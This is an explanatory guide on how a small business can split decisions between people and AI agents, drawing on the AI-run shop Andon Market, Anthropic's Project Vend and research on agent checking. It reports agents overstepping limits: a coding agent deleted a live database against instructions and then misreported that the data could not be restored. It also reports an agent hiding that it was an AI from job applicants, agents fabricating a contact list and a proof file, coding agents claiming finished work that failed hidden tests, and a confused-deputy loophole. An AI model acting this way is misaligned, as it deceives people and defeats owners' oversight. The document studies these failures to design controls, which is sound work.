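Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in working businesses, has tried giving an agent most of these decisions in a real shop. It had already helped Anthropic run Project Vend, an AI-managed vending business. In 2026 the startup's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month. Observer reported that they gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. They told Luna to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

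The shop run by the AI agent Luna shows what happens when an agent gets wide powers over ordinary retail decisions. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The company had two founders, paid staff and a research lab watching the logs, so it was not a one-person company.

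People kept the tasks that required a legal person. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) quotes Petersson as saying that Andon Labs helped with the lease, and with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. The lab also formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. When Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab handle the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

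To hire staff, Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When asked why, it told the lab that saying so at the start would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Luna initially hired two people, at $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish account based on the New York Times.

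Luna made several mistakes in running the shop. It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It kept buying candles. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront who turned out to be in Afghanistan, and its logo came out different each time it drew it. It scheduled no one for one day of the opening weekend and had to find someone at the last minute. Spider's Web reports that mistakes in the rota later closed the shop for several days.

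Another failure was about decision rights. Two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, when Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not accept cash, cards or payment apps because nobody had authorised staff to take money. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna about payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. The Next Web rightly treats this as a reliability problem, but a one-line rule letting staff take payment when the agent is down would also have let the employee complete the sale.

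**Finances.** The balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which follows a report in TIME. The German trade site etailment (2026) puts income and the cost of running the AI at about $20,000 each over the same period. It also reports that Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the usual price was $25.

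These figures are incomplete. A $38,814 fall in the balance plus $20,000 of income implies spending of about $58,800. Five months' rent and the AI bill would come to $57,500, leaving about $1,300 for wages, stock and decorating. Andon Labs must have paid some costs from other funds, so the shop probably lost more than the fall in its balance. Luna estimated that the shop cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, Observer reported earlier in the year. The founders had said from the start that they didn't expect a profit.

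### Who dismissed the employee?

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that the AI agent Luna had dismissed a member of staff, which the lab believed no AI had done before. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. Several outlets' reports of the logs suggest that people had a larger part in the dismissal than this account implies.

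Months earlier the lab had asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for employees. It didn't, so Luna wrote a handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the handbook's attendance policy said that three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning to shorter hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory, the notes and text available to the model when it acts.

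One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna excused the lateness each time. When the employee wrote to say they would be in at 10.45, Luna replied that this was no problem and told them not to rush. The employee clocked in at 11.08. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's article.

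Eventually the lab told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning, noting that there was "no prior formal step on file". A staff member at the lab then told Luna that several conversations about lateness had already taken place offline, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. Petersson later conceded to TIME that this was a leading question.

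People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation with a human, according to Pirate Wires (2026). According to the lab's write-up, as summarised in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), Luna was then too quick to replace the employee, recommending a candidate who had missed their first interview and was possibly underqualified.

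Luna's policy called for a warning before dismissal, but accounts conflict over whether the employee had received any. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressively stronger warnings for months and arranged extra training. Mint and etailment report that it issued none, although etailment counts 27 late arrivals instead of 17. Luna's remark about having no formal step on file is the best evidence available, and it fits the second version. The offline conversations may still have amounted to warnings that Luna didn't know about.

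Fama and Jensen's four steps help to show who decided what. The table compares the dismissal with Luna's routine buying.

| Step | The dismissal | Buying stock |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The lab asked for a review. Luna proposed a warning, then dismissal after the leading question | Luna chose the goods |
| Ratification | People at the lab reviewed the recommendation | The lab had approved a budget in advance, and Luna chose within it |
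| Implementation | People at the lab carried it out | Luna placed the orders |
| Monitoring | The lab studied the logs and criticised the choice of replacement | The lab studied the logs and the falling balance |

The dismissal formally followed Fama and Jensen's advice, since an agent proposed it and people approved it. But the lab had prompted the proposal, supplied the decisive facts and hinted at the answer, so when its reviewers agreed with Luna, they were largely agreeing with a colleague's suggestion. Luna's first answer, the warning, was more informative than its second because nobody had yet suggested an answer. Reviewers who want an agent's independent view should ask for it before revealing their own.

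In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lab had both formal and real authority over the dismissal. The lab knew about the offline conversations, and Luna did not. Luna had real authority over the candles and toilet seat covers, which it chose without anyone checking until later. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* Petersson's description of businesses that run without a single human decision-maker. That description fits the shop's purchasing much better than its management of staff.

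The dismissal may still have been right. Petersson thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner, and a co-worker told Pirate Wires that the employee had been unreliable. The same co-worker called the job the easiest he had ever had and Luna "a damn near non-entity". The problem for most of those months was that Luna didn't monitor attendance as it was supposed to, and for a long time nobody checked whether it had.

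### When is a decision worth checking?

Andon Labs could afford to have researchers read its agent's logs. An owner with less time needs a way of choosing which decisions to read. A check pays for itself when

error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching the error > cost of checking.

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each check takes six minutes of someone's time at $40 an hour, or $4. The check then breaks even when a mistake would lose $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $333. Checking a $40 refund prevents an average loss of 48 cents, so the refund should go through without review. Checking a $5,000 order prevents an average loss of $60 if a mistaken order would waste the full amount, so someone should review it.

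The loss from a mistake is often smaller than the price. If the supplier would take back the $5,000 of stock for a 5% fee, a mistake costs $250 and the check is no longer worth $4. The loss can also be much larger than the price, as when a refusal over €15 drives away a café that spends €3,000 a year.

Reviewers also block some correct decisions. If they block 2% of good orders and each blocked order costs $100 in delay, the cost of every check rises by about $1.96, and the break-even loss rises from $333 to almost $500. Where an agent is clearly better than its owner at a task, this extra cost can exceed the losses that the checks prevent. The 60% catch rate is also an assumption, and people may notice far fewer errors.

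If one in twenty of the kitchenware shop's decisions is wrong, as guessed earlier, and each check takes three minutes at €40 an hour, or €2, then checking breaks even when a wrong decision would lose the shop about €67. The shop's €50 limit on automatic refunds is below that. A €400 order is well above it, and checking the order prevents an average loss of €12.

The formula is a good guide for frequent decisions of moderate value, but it can mislead an owner elsewhere. For example, a fraudster might email the purchasing agent, posing as a supplier with a new bank account. If one email in 50,000 leads the agent to send €20,000 to a fraudster, the average loss is 40 cents an email, so by the formula a €2 check isn't worth its cost. But a single such loss would put a shop with €15,000 in the bank out of business. Averages are useful to someone who can absorb the individual losses, and a sole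 owner often can't. It is safer to remove the agent's ability to change payment details altogether.

The formula also counts only the owner's money. If Andon Market had dismissed the wrong person, the shop would have lost a few weeks to recruitment and the employee would have lost their wages. If the kitchenware shop's customer agent told someone that a glass dish was safe over a gas flame, the customer could be burnt and the shop might never hear about it. An owner can add other people's losses to the sum, but it is hard to put a sensible figure on an injury. It is simpler to review every decision that could seriously hurt someone, whatever result the formula gives, in addition to anything the law requires for dismissals.

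The timing of a person's check also matters. If the advertising agent sets a bid too high, the owner can lower it that evening and lose only a few euros, so checking afterwards is good enough. An email to 4,000 customers can't be recalled. Approval gates, the points where an agent must stop until a person agrees, are most useful just before actions like this. An owner who has time for only a few gates should put them before irreversible actions rather than before expensive ones that can be undone.

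Mistakes by software also tend to repeat. An agent that misreads a supplier's pack size will probably do so on every order, and one that lists an €80 pan at €8 may sell forty overnight. Each sale loses €72, only just over the shop's threshold, but the forty together lose €2,880. The owner should therefore apply the formula to the pricing decision, counting every sale that follows from it. Total limits help for the same reason. Without the weekly cap of €2,000, a purchasing agent could place many orders that each look too small to worry about.

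Finally, the formula requires an error rate, which a new user of an agent doesn't have. The owner can get a rough estimate by checking a random sample of decisions. If the owner checks 50 and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (three divided by the number checked gives the 95% upper limit). At 6%, the break-even loss in the dollar example falls from $333 to $111. Bringing the upper limit down to 2% takes about 150 decisions without an error, and the owner may have to start again after a model update. A cautious owner will begin with low thresholds and raise them as the sample grows.

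### Two proposals from 2026

Tomašev and colleagues' *Intelligent AI Delegation* and Koch and Wellbrock's Human Responsibility Core both offer help with dividing decisions between people and AI agents, but their starting points differ.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the delegator first consider, among other things, how critical the task is, how easy it is to reverse and how easy the result is to verify. If nobody can verify the result, the delegator should break the task into parts small enough to verify. Permissions should be no wider than the task needs, with human approval where the stakes are high. They accept that this is too much trouble for short, routine, low-stakes tasks.

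Koch and Wellbrock's approach centres on the responsibility that people keep, however much of the work agents take on. Their agent charter names the person who holds that responsibility. They focus on small and medium-sized firms, where an agent can easily end up with no owner because the colleague who set it up has moved to another job.

Tomašev and colleagues would probably agree with Koch and Wellbrock that a person needed to be involved in the dismissal at Andon Market. It was hard to verify, hard to reverse and serious for the employee, so a person should approve it under Tomašev and colleagues' criteria, and Koch and Wellbrock would have wanted a person to own it throughout. They disagree about routine work such as matching bills to the bank statement, where only Tomašev and colleagues would let accountability pass to the agent.

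Koch and Wellbrock's approach gives a sole owner little help in setting limits. In a firm of forty people, naming an owner for each agent means staff know whom to ask. In a one-person company, the same name is on every charter, and that doesn't give the owner time to read the orders. Tomašev and colleagues' questions about stakes, reversibility and verification help distinguish between decisions, so the kitchenware shop can use them to decide how much freedom each agent gets. It can use Koch and Wellbrock's principle to remember who answers for the result.

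### Decision rights in the kitchenware shop

The table below applies all of this to the example shop. A "standing rule" is a decision the owner has ratified in advance. The payment, ordering and advertising accounts should enforce the limits.

The owner takes all four steps for new suppliers and for changes to the agents. This is consistent with Fama and Jensen's argument, because the owner bears the loss, but nobody else will catch a mistake. As an easy substitute for a colleague's check, the owner can call a number they already had or wait overnight before going ahead. In the table, the bookkeeping agent also helps check purchases, which is useful only if it works from the delivery note and the invoice rather than the purchasing agent's account of what it bought.

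| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who carries it out | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to €50 | Customer agent | Standing rule | Customer agent | Owner reads ten a week, chosen at random |
| Refund above €50 | Customer agent | Owner | Customer agent | Owner, in the monthly accounts |
| Refusal of a refund | Customer agent | Owner | Customer agent | Owner looks at complaints that come back |
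| Answer about product safety | Customer agent drafts it from the manufacturer's instructions | Owner | Customer agent | Owner keeps a file of approved answers |
| Order of up to €400 from an approved supplier | Purchasing agent | Owner | Purchasing agent | Bookkeeping agent matches delivery and invoice; owner reviews sales each quarter |
| Order above €400 | Purchasing agent, or owner | Owner, after looking at past sales | Owner | Same as for smaller orders |
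| New supplier or new bank details | Owner | Owner, after phoning a known number | Owner | Owner confirms that the first payment arrived |
| Adverts within the weekly budget | Advertising agent | Standing rule | Advertising agent | Owner compares spending with sales each week |
| Email to all customers | Advertising agent | Owner | Advertising agent | Owner reads the replies |
| Price change of more than 10% | Purchasing agent | Owner | Purchasing agent | Owner looks at the next day's sales |
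| Entry of a bill in the accounts | Bookkeeping agent | Standing rule | Bookkeeping agent | Owner checks twenty a month against the bank statement |
| Hiring or dropping a paid contractor | Owner | Owner | Owner, in person or by phone | Owner, after three months |
| Change to an agent's limits, tools or model | Owner | Owner, after a night's delay | Owner | Owner reruns old cases with known answers |

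## Can one agent manage or check another?

The kitchenware shop's owner approves every order, refused refund and email to all customers. Another agent could take over some of this by managing the four agents or checking their work. That would save the owner time, but the new agent might make the same mistakes as the agents it supervises.

### Four ways to arrange the agents

A manager agent is an AI agent that sets goals for other agents or approves their proposals. Using a manager agent is one of four common arrangements under a single owner.

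| Arrangement | What it saves the owner | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with many tools | Writing several briefs and passing information between agents | An early mistake that the agent later records as correct |
| Specialists who each report to the owner | Hunting for the source of a fault | Agents working against each other |
| A manager agent over specialists | Routine approvals and coordination | What the specialists first proposed |
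| A separate checking agent | The first reading of finished work | Mistakes that both agents make |

A single agent is the simplest to set up. It handles complaints about cracked mugs and orders for new mugs, so it can connect the two. But it needs access to everything, so one fraudulent email could affect both the ordering account and the books.

Because the shop uses specialist agents, the owner can deny the bookkeeping agent any power to buy things, and knows which agent to check when an order is wrong. But the owner has to notice when the advertising agent promotes a pan that the purchasing agent has stopped ordering.

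A manager agent could settle that conflict and send the owner one summary each evening instead of four. The owner would no longer see the proposals the manager agent had changed or turned down. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner would keep formal authority, but real authority would pass to the manager agent, which may have only the information the specialists gave it.

A checking agent only reads finished work and accepts or rejects it. This saves the owner time, but the owner may look less carefully at a bad order that the agent has marked as checked.

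Every extra agent also creates another point where information can get lost. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent would find the field empty and ask. The shop's owner can likewise have agents exchange product codes, quantities and prices in fixed fields.

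*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis that could be divided into separate parts, agents under a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the previous one, agents working independently scored 70% lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to worsen results where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents sharing a fixed budget use part of it to communicate, so an owner willing to pay for more computing might see smaller losses.

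The same experiments give some support for having a coordinator check the work. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their output. The researchers measured those errors in the records of the agents' steps, so the figures don't directly measure bad orders or lost money.

On this evidence, specialist agents suit the shop's refunds and bookkeeping, which have little to do with each other. A single agent is probably better for planning the spring range, where the budget determines the order, the order determines the delivery date, and the delivery date determines when the adverts can start.

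### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried two of these arrangements in a real shop. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, began as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In phase one, a single agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

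The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold tungsten cubes, a popular joke purchase among staff, at a loss because it quoted prices without checking their cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. After an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

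Claudius proposed, approved and applied its own discounts, so a customer had only one agent to persuade. Anthropic thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which an agent called Seymour Cash was given the job of managing Claudius. As "CEO", it was to set targets for Claudius and rule on its requests to treat customers leniently. Another new agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other branded goods. The company also moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a stock system that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

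After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the CEO agent approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

The total given away could therefore have risen even as discounts fell. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 15 refunds of $12 in a month, for a total of $380. If discounts fall by 80% to 20 and refunds triple to 45, the total rises to $580. Anthropic reported changes in the number of discounts and refunds, not their value, so the actual effect is unclear. It did conclude that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO. An owner who tries a manager agent should track everything the business gives away, since a target for discounts alone can lead to more giveaways of other kinds.

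Anthropic's explanation is that the CEO agent ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which stopped after Anthropic changed their instructions.

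A manager agent has little control if its subordinate can easily be persuaded that someone else is in charge, as Claudius was. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, staff convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that colleagues had backed a particular choice. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the project's human overseers had to step in.

Anthropic gives more credit to procedures and to the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius. Looking up costs and delivery times led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business made a steady weekly profit from October 2025.

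The shop's steady profits cannot be attributed to any single change, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and agents during the same period. It also opened shops in New York and London, and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic did not run a comparison shop without a CEO agent. The steady profits began shortly after it released Sonnet 4.5, so the better model may explain some of them.

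The case for procedures is still fairly good, since an agent that looks up an item's cost before quoting a price is less likely to sell it at a loss. The case for separate roles is weaker because Clothius sold different products, some of which would have been profitable whoever sold them. The tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. Clothius's branded hats lost about 50% on each sale, according to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's charts.

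A sole owner can test a proposed manager agent more cleanly than Anthropic did. For two weeks, the agent could record its decision on each request without the power to act on it. The owner would decide as usual, then compare the two sets of decisions. If the agent approves nearly everything, it isn't worth paying for.

### Segregation of duties with too few people

Under segregation of duties, a buyer who invents a supplier needs accomplices to approve, pay and record the fake invoices. If the buyer makes an honest mistake, a colleague who has no reason to defend it has a chance to catch it.

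Very small firms can't separate every duty, so auditors usually recommend compensating controls, which are checks that partly make up for the missing separation. For example, the owner can get the statement directly from the bank, read the full list of payments, trace a few back to invoices and count some of the stock. The firm can also pay an outside accountant to reconcile its accounts with the bank, or ask the bank to require a second approval for large payments.

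This advice fits the kitchenware shop well because it relies on an owner who stands apart from the daily bookkeeping, which the agents do here. But an agent has no use for stolen money, so the owner has more reason to worry about outsiders deceiving the agent and about ordinary errors.

Segregation of duties limits what each worker can access and provides independent judgement. Dividing work between agents can limit access even if they all run on the same model. If the purchasing agent can't access the accounts, a fraudulent email that deceives it can't also make it alter them. Each agent needs its own login for this to work, because a shared password would give them all the same access.

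An agent that lacks permission for an action can get around the limit by asking an agent that has permission, if the second agent treats the request as authorised. Reid and colleagues call this loophole the confused deputy. For example, a persistent customer might persuade the shop's customer agent that he is owed €350 of pans. The customer agent can't order stock, but it can ask the purchasing agent for "replacements", and the owner would then see an ordinary order waiting for approval. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action. In the shop, the purchasing agent could reject any replacement order that doesn't match both a complaint and an original sale.

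Independent judgement is harder to provide, because a second agent is useful only if it notices mistakes that the first one missed.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

A checking agent from another developer may still share some of the first agent's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. An owner who buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than they would expect from two different brands.

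Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information a panel of models provides. For a panel of *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effective votes is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors, *φ*, was 0.391, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 would mean the models always erred together. At that correlation, the nine models are worth 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, a first agent and one checker are worth about 1.44, so the checker adds less than half a vote.

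When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. The test sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable disagreements. People's errors also overlapped, but less. The human comparison gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three sets of questions.

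Other studies support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or instruction style did not remove their shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

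Some pairs of models fail together less often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how much structure the raw text of 38 models had in common, then compared the models' wrong answers on unrelated tests. The pairs whose text differed most still shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The association was modest, and a small organisation is unlikely to run such an analysis. The study does show that whether two models come from different companies is a poor measure of their independence.

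Most of these figures come from questions with a few fixed answers, where every model may pick the same wrong one. Bookkeeping and purchasing offer many more ways to be wrong, so models may make identical mistakes less often there. But agents that work together can also pass mistakes to each other. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents from several companies organised an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real.

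### Can one model review another's work?

The most discouraging evidence on AI reviewers comes from programming. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Models often declared a request finished because their own tests passed, although hidden tests showed a mistake. The next request then failed about twice as often.

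Cuadron and Gupta also had each model review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. The models judged correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

If these rates applied to the shop's purchasing and five in every hundred orders were bad, a lenient checker would catch at most about one of the five. A strict checker would reject 39 to 55 of the 95 good orders, and the owner would have to review each rejected order. That would be more work than approving the more expensive orders without a checker.

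Other experiments found clearer benefits. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6% of them. It reached 84.5% when it reviewed its own drafts and 89.7% when Claude reviewed them, so most of the gain came from having any review at all. When Claude wrote the draft, neither reviewer improved on Claude working alone.

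Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. When a top model from another developer did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one. Song is the only author and the work is a preprint, so its results need repeating.

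*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a model from another family check solutions often helped more than self-checking, which helped little. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning.

The experiments' results probably differ partly because they used different kinds of mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta took theirs from work that an agent had declared finished, so every reviewer faced errors that the model that made them had failed to catch. The code also belonged to larger projects, whereas a self-contained problem gives the reviewer all the information it needs. A checker in the shop would often face the harder task, because agents usually submit work only once they have found nothing wrong with it.

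A checking agent is more likely to help if it has information that the first agent didn't use. Suppose a supplier sells glasses in packs of twelve, and the purchasing agent mistakenly orders 24 packs instead of 24 glasses. A checker that reads only the supplier's page and the agent's explanation could easily make the same mistake. One that compares the order with last year's sales would find that the shop was about to buy 288 glasses, perhaps three years' supply. The bookkeeping agent's check on purchases relies on outside records for the same reason.

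Feedback from outside the agents can help even when it isn't detailed. Cuadron and Gupta found that the share of completed chains of requests rose from 51% to 59% when agents were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the work. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, later requests were no more likely to fail than if it had never made the mistake. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating that something was wrong.

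Cuadron and Gupta advise users to check a piece of work before building on it. In the shop, that would include a new supplier's price list, since the agents might use it for hundreds of orders and price changes. Ten minutes spent comparing the list with the original would be more useful than ten minutes spent checking the orders that follow. They also found that false alarms do little harm if they are rare. Wrongly rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered performance by at most two percentage points.

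### Limits that need no one's attention

An ordinary program can check an order against a fixed limit based on last year's sales. It applies the same rule every time, so it is much more dependable than an instruction to an agent. It can't judge whether an order is wise, but it works while the owner is asleep or too busy to review approvals.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system. Although the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, it deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

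Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. The agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a convincing confession whether or not it is accurate. The technical failure is clearer. The agent could delete the live database, and its instructions were the only safeguard.

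Masad's main remedy was to separate the database that developers experiment on from the one that customers use. He said this would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. An agent with access only to the experimental database can't delete the live one, even if it badly misreads its instructions. Replit also improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

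Instructions are still useful for things that account settings can't enforce, such as good manners towards customers. But the shop's agents take 120 actions a day, or 43,800 a year. If each action had a relevant instruction and the agents followed it 99.9% of the time, they would still break instructions about 44 times a year. Most of these lapses might be trivial, but the owner can't control which ones happen.

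The shop could use five kinds of built-in limit.

| Limit | How the shop applies it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The ordering account refuses the agent's orders above €400 and stops at €2,000 a week | The shop buys €2,000 of unsaleable stock in a week |
| Read-only access | The bookkeeping agent can read the bank statement but can't make payments | It records a payment wrongly |
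| Payment before ordering | The shop orders special items only after the customer has paid | The customer returns the item |
| Tested backup | A program copies the databases every night to a place the agents can't reach | The shop loses up to a day's changes |
| Stop condition | The payment account blocks further refunds after 20 in a day | The agent has already paid out up to €1,000 |

Anthropic used two of these limits in Project Vend. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so a person had to make every purchase. It could also send customers payment links and collect the money before ordering, which protected it from people who asked for something expensive and then changed their minds. Payment in advance requires none of the owner's attention, but it would annoy a restaurant that normally pays thirty days after delivery.

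Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks. An agent that can read customers' addresses and send email could reveal those addresses. The bookkeeping agent doesn't need to write to customers, so the owner can leave email out of its tools.

The shop can depend on a backup only if someone has tested restoring it. Once a month, the owner could load the latest copy onto a spare system, open ten recent orders and compare the total with the live records. The agents' logins must not be able to delete the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the live records and the copies. A backup can't recall an email or recover money from a fraudster, so the shop also needs approval gates and spending caps.

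Stop conditions should include limits on time and messages as well as money. A message limit would have ended the CEO agent's night-time conversations, and could also help with runaway messaging like that at HurumoAI, a start-up staffed mostly by agents. If a manager agent has started other agents, switching it off may leave them running. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should automatically shut down every agent below it, and that each agent should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

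The owner also has to decide what happens after a stop. At Andon Market, staff couldn't take payment while the agent Luna was offline. If the kitchenware shop's refunds stop at 20, the customer agent could tell the next customer that a person will reply the following day. Twenty is twice the shop's usual number, so an ordinary busy day shouldn't trigger the limit.

Limits can be wrong or missing, and the owner may not find out until an agent exceeds one. The owner can test them in a few minutes by asking the purchasing agent to place an order for €401, or the bookkeeping agent to pay a €1 bill. The ordering account and the bank should reject these transactions, even when the owner requests them and the agent attempts them. The agents must not be able to change the limits, so the owner should keep the administrator's password out of every system the agents can read.

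## How many agents can one person supervise?

Built-in limits keep working while the owner sleeps, but some agent actions still need a person. The number of agents the owner can supervise depends on how long each one can work alone and how much of the owner's time it then takes. Robotics researchers faced the same problem more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one person to direct several robots at once.

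### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents one person can operate at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. If each robot takes up a sixth of someone's time, that person can operate six.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, express the same calculation with two periods of time. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working at its best again. The formula is

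fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of its owner's attention. While it works alone, the owner has time to deal with five others, and so can supervise six in total. This number is called the fan-out (20 ÷ 4 + 1). It leaves the owner no spare time, and Crandall and colleagues present it as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently.

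The kitchenware shop's agents do different jobs, so a second test from Crandall and colleagues suits them better. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose the customer agent can go 20 minutes without help before customers lose patience. If the owner spends 15 minutes on purchasing, then 10 on adverts and 20 on the books, the customer agent could wait 45 minutes. The arrangement fails the test even if the owner is idle for half the day. Splitting the bookkeeping into short sessions would help.

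Owners can lengthen the neglect time by accepting lower standards or by slowing an agent down. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing it down may achieve nothing. For example, an advertising agent that changes its bids half as often needs less attention but also does less work.

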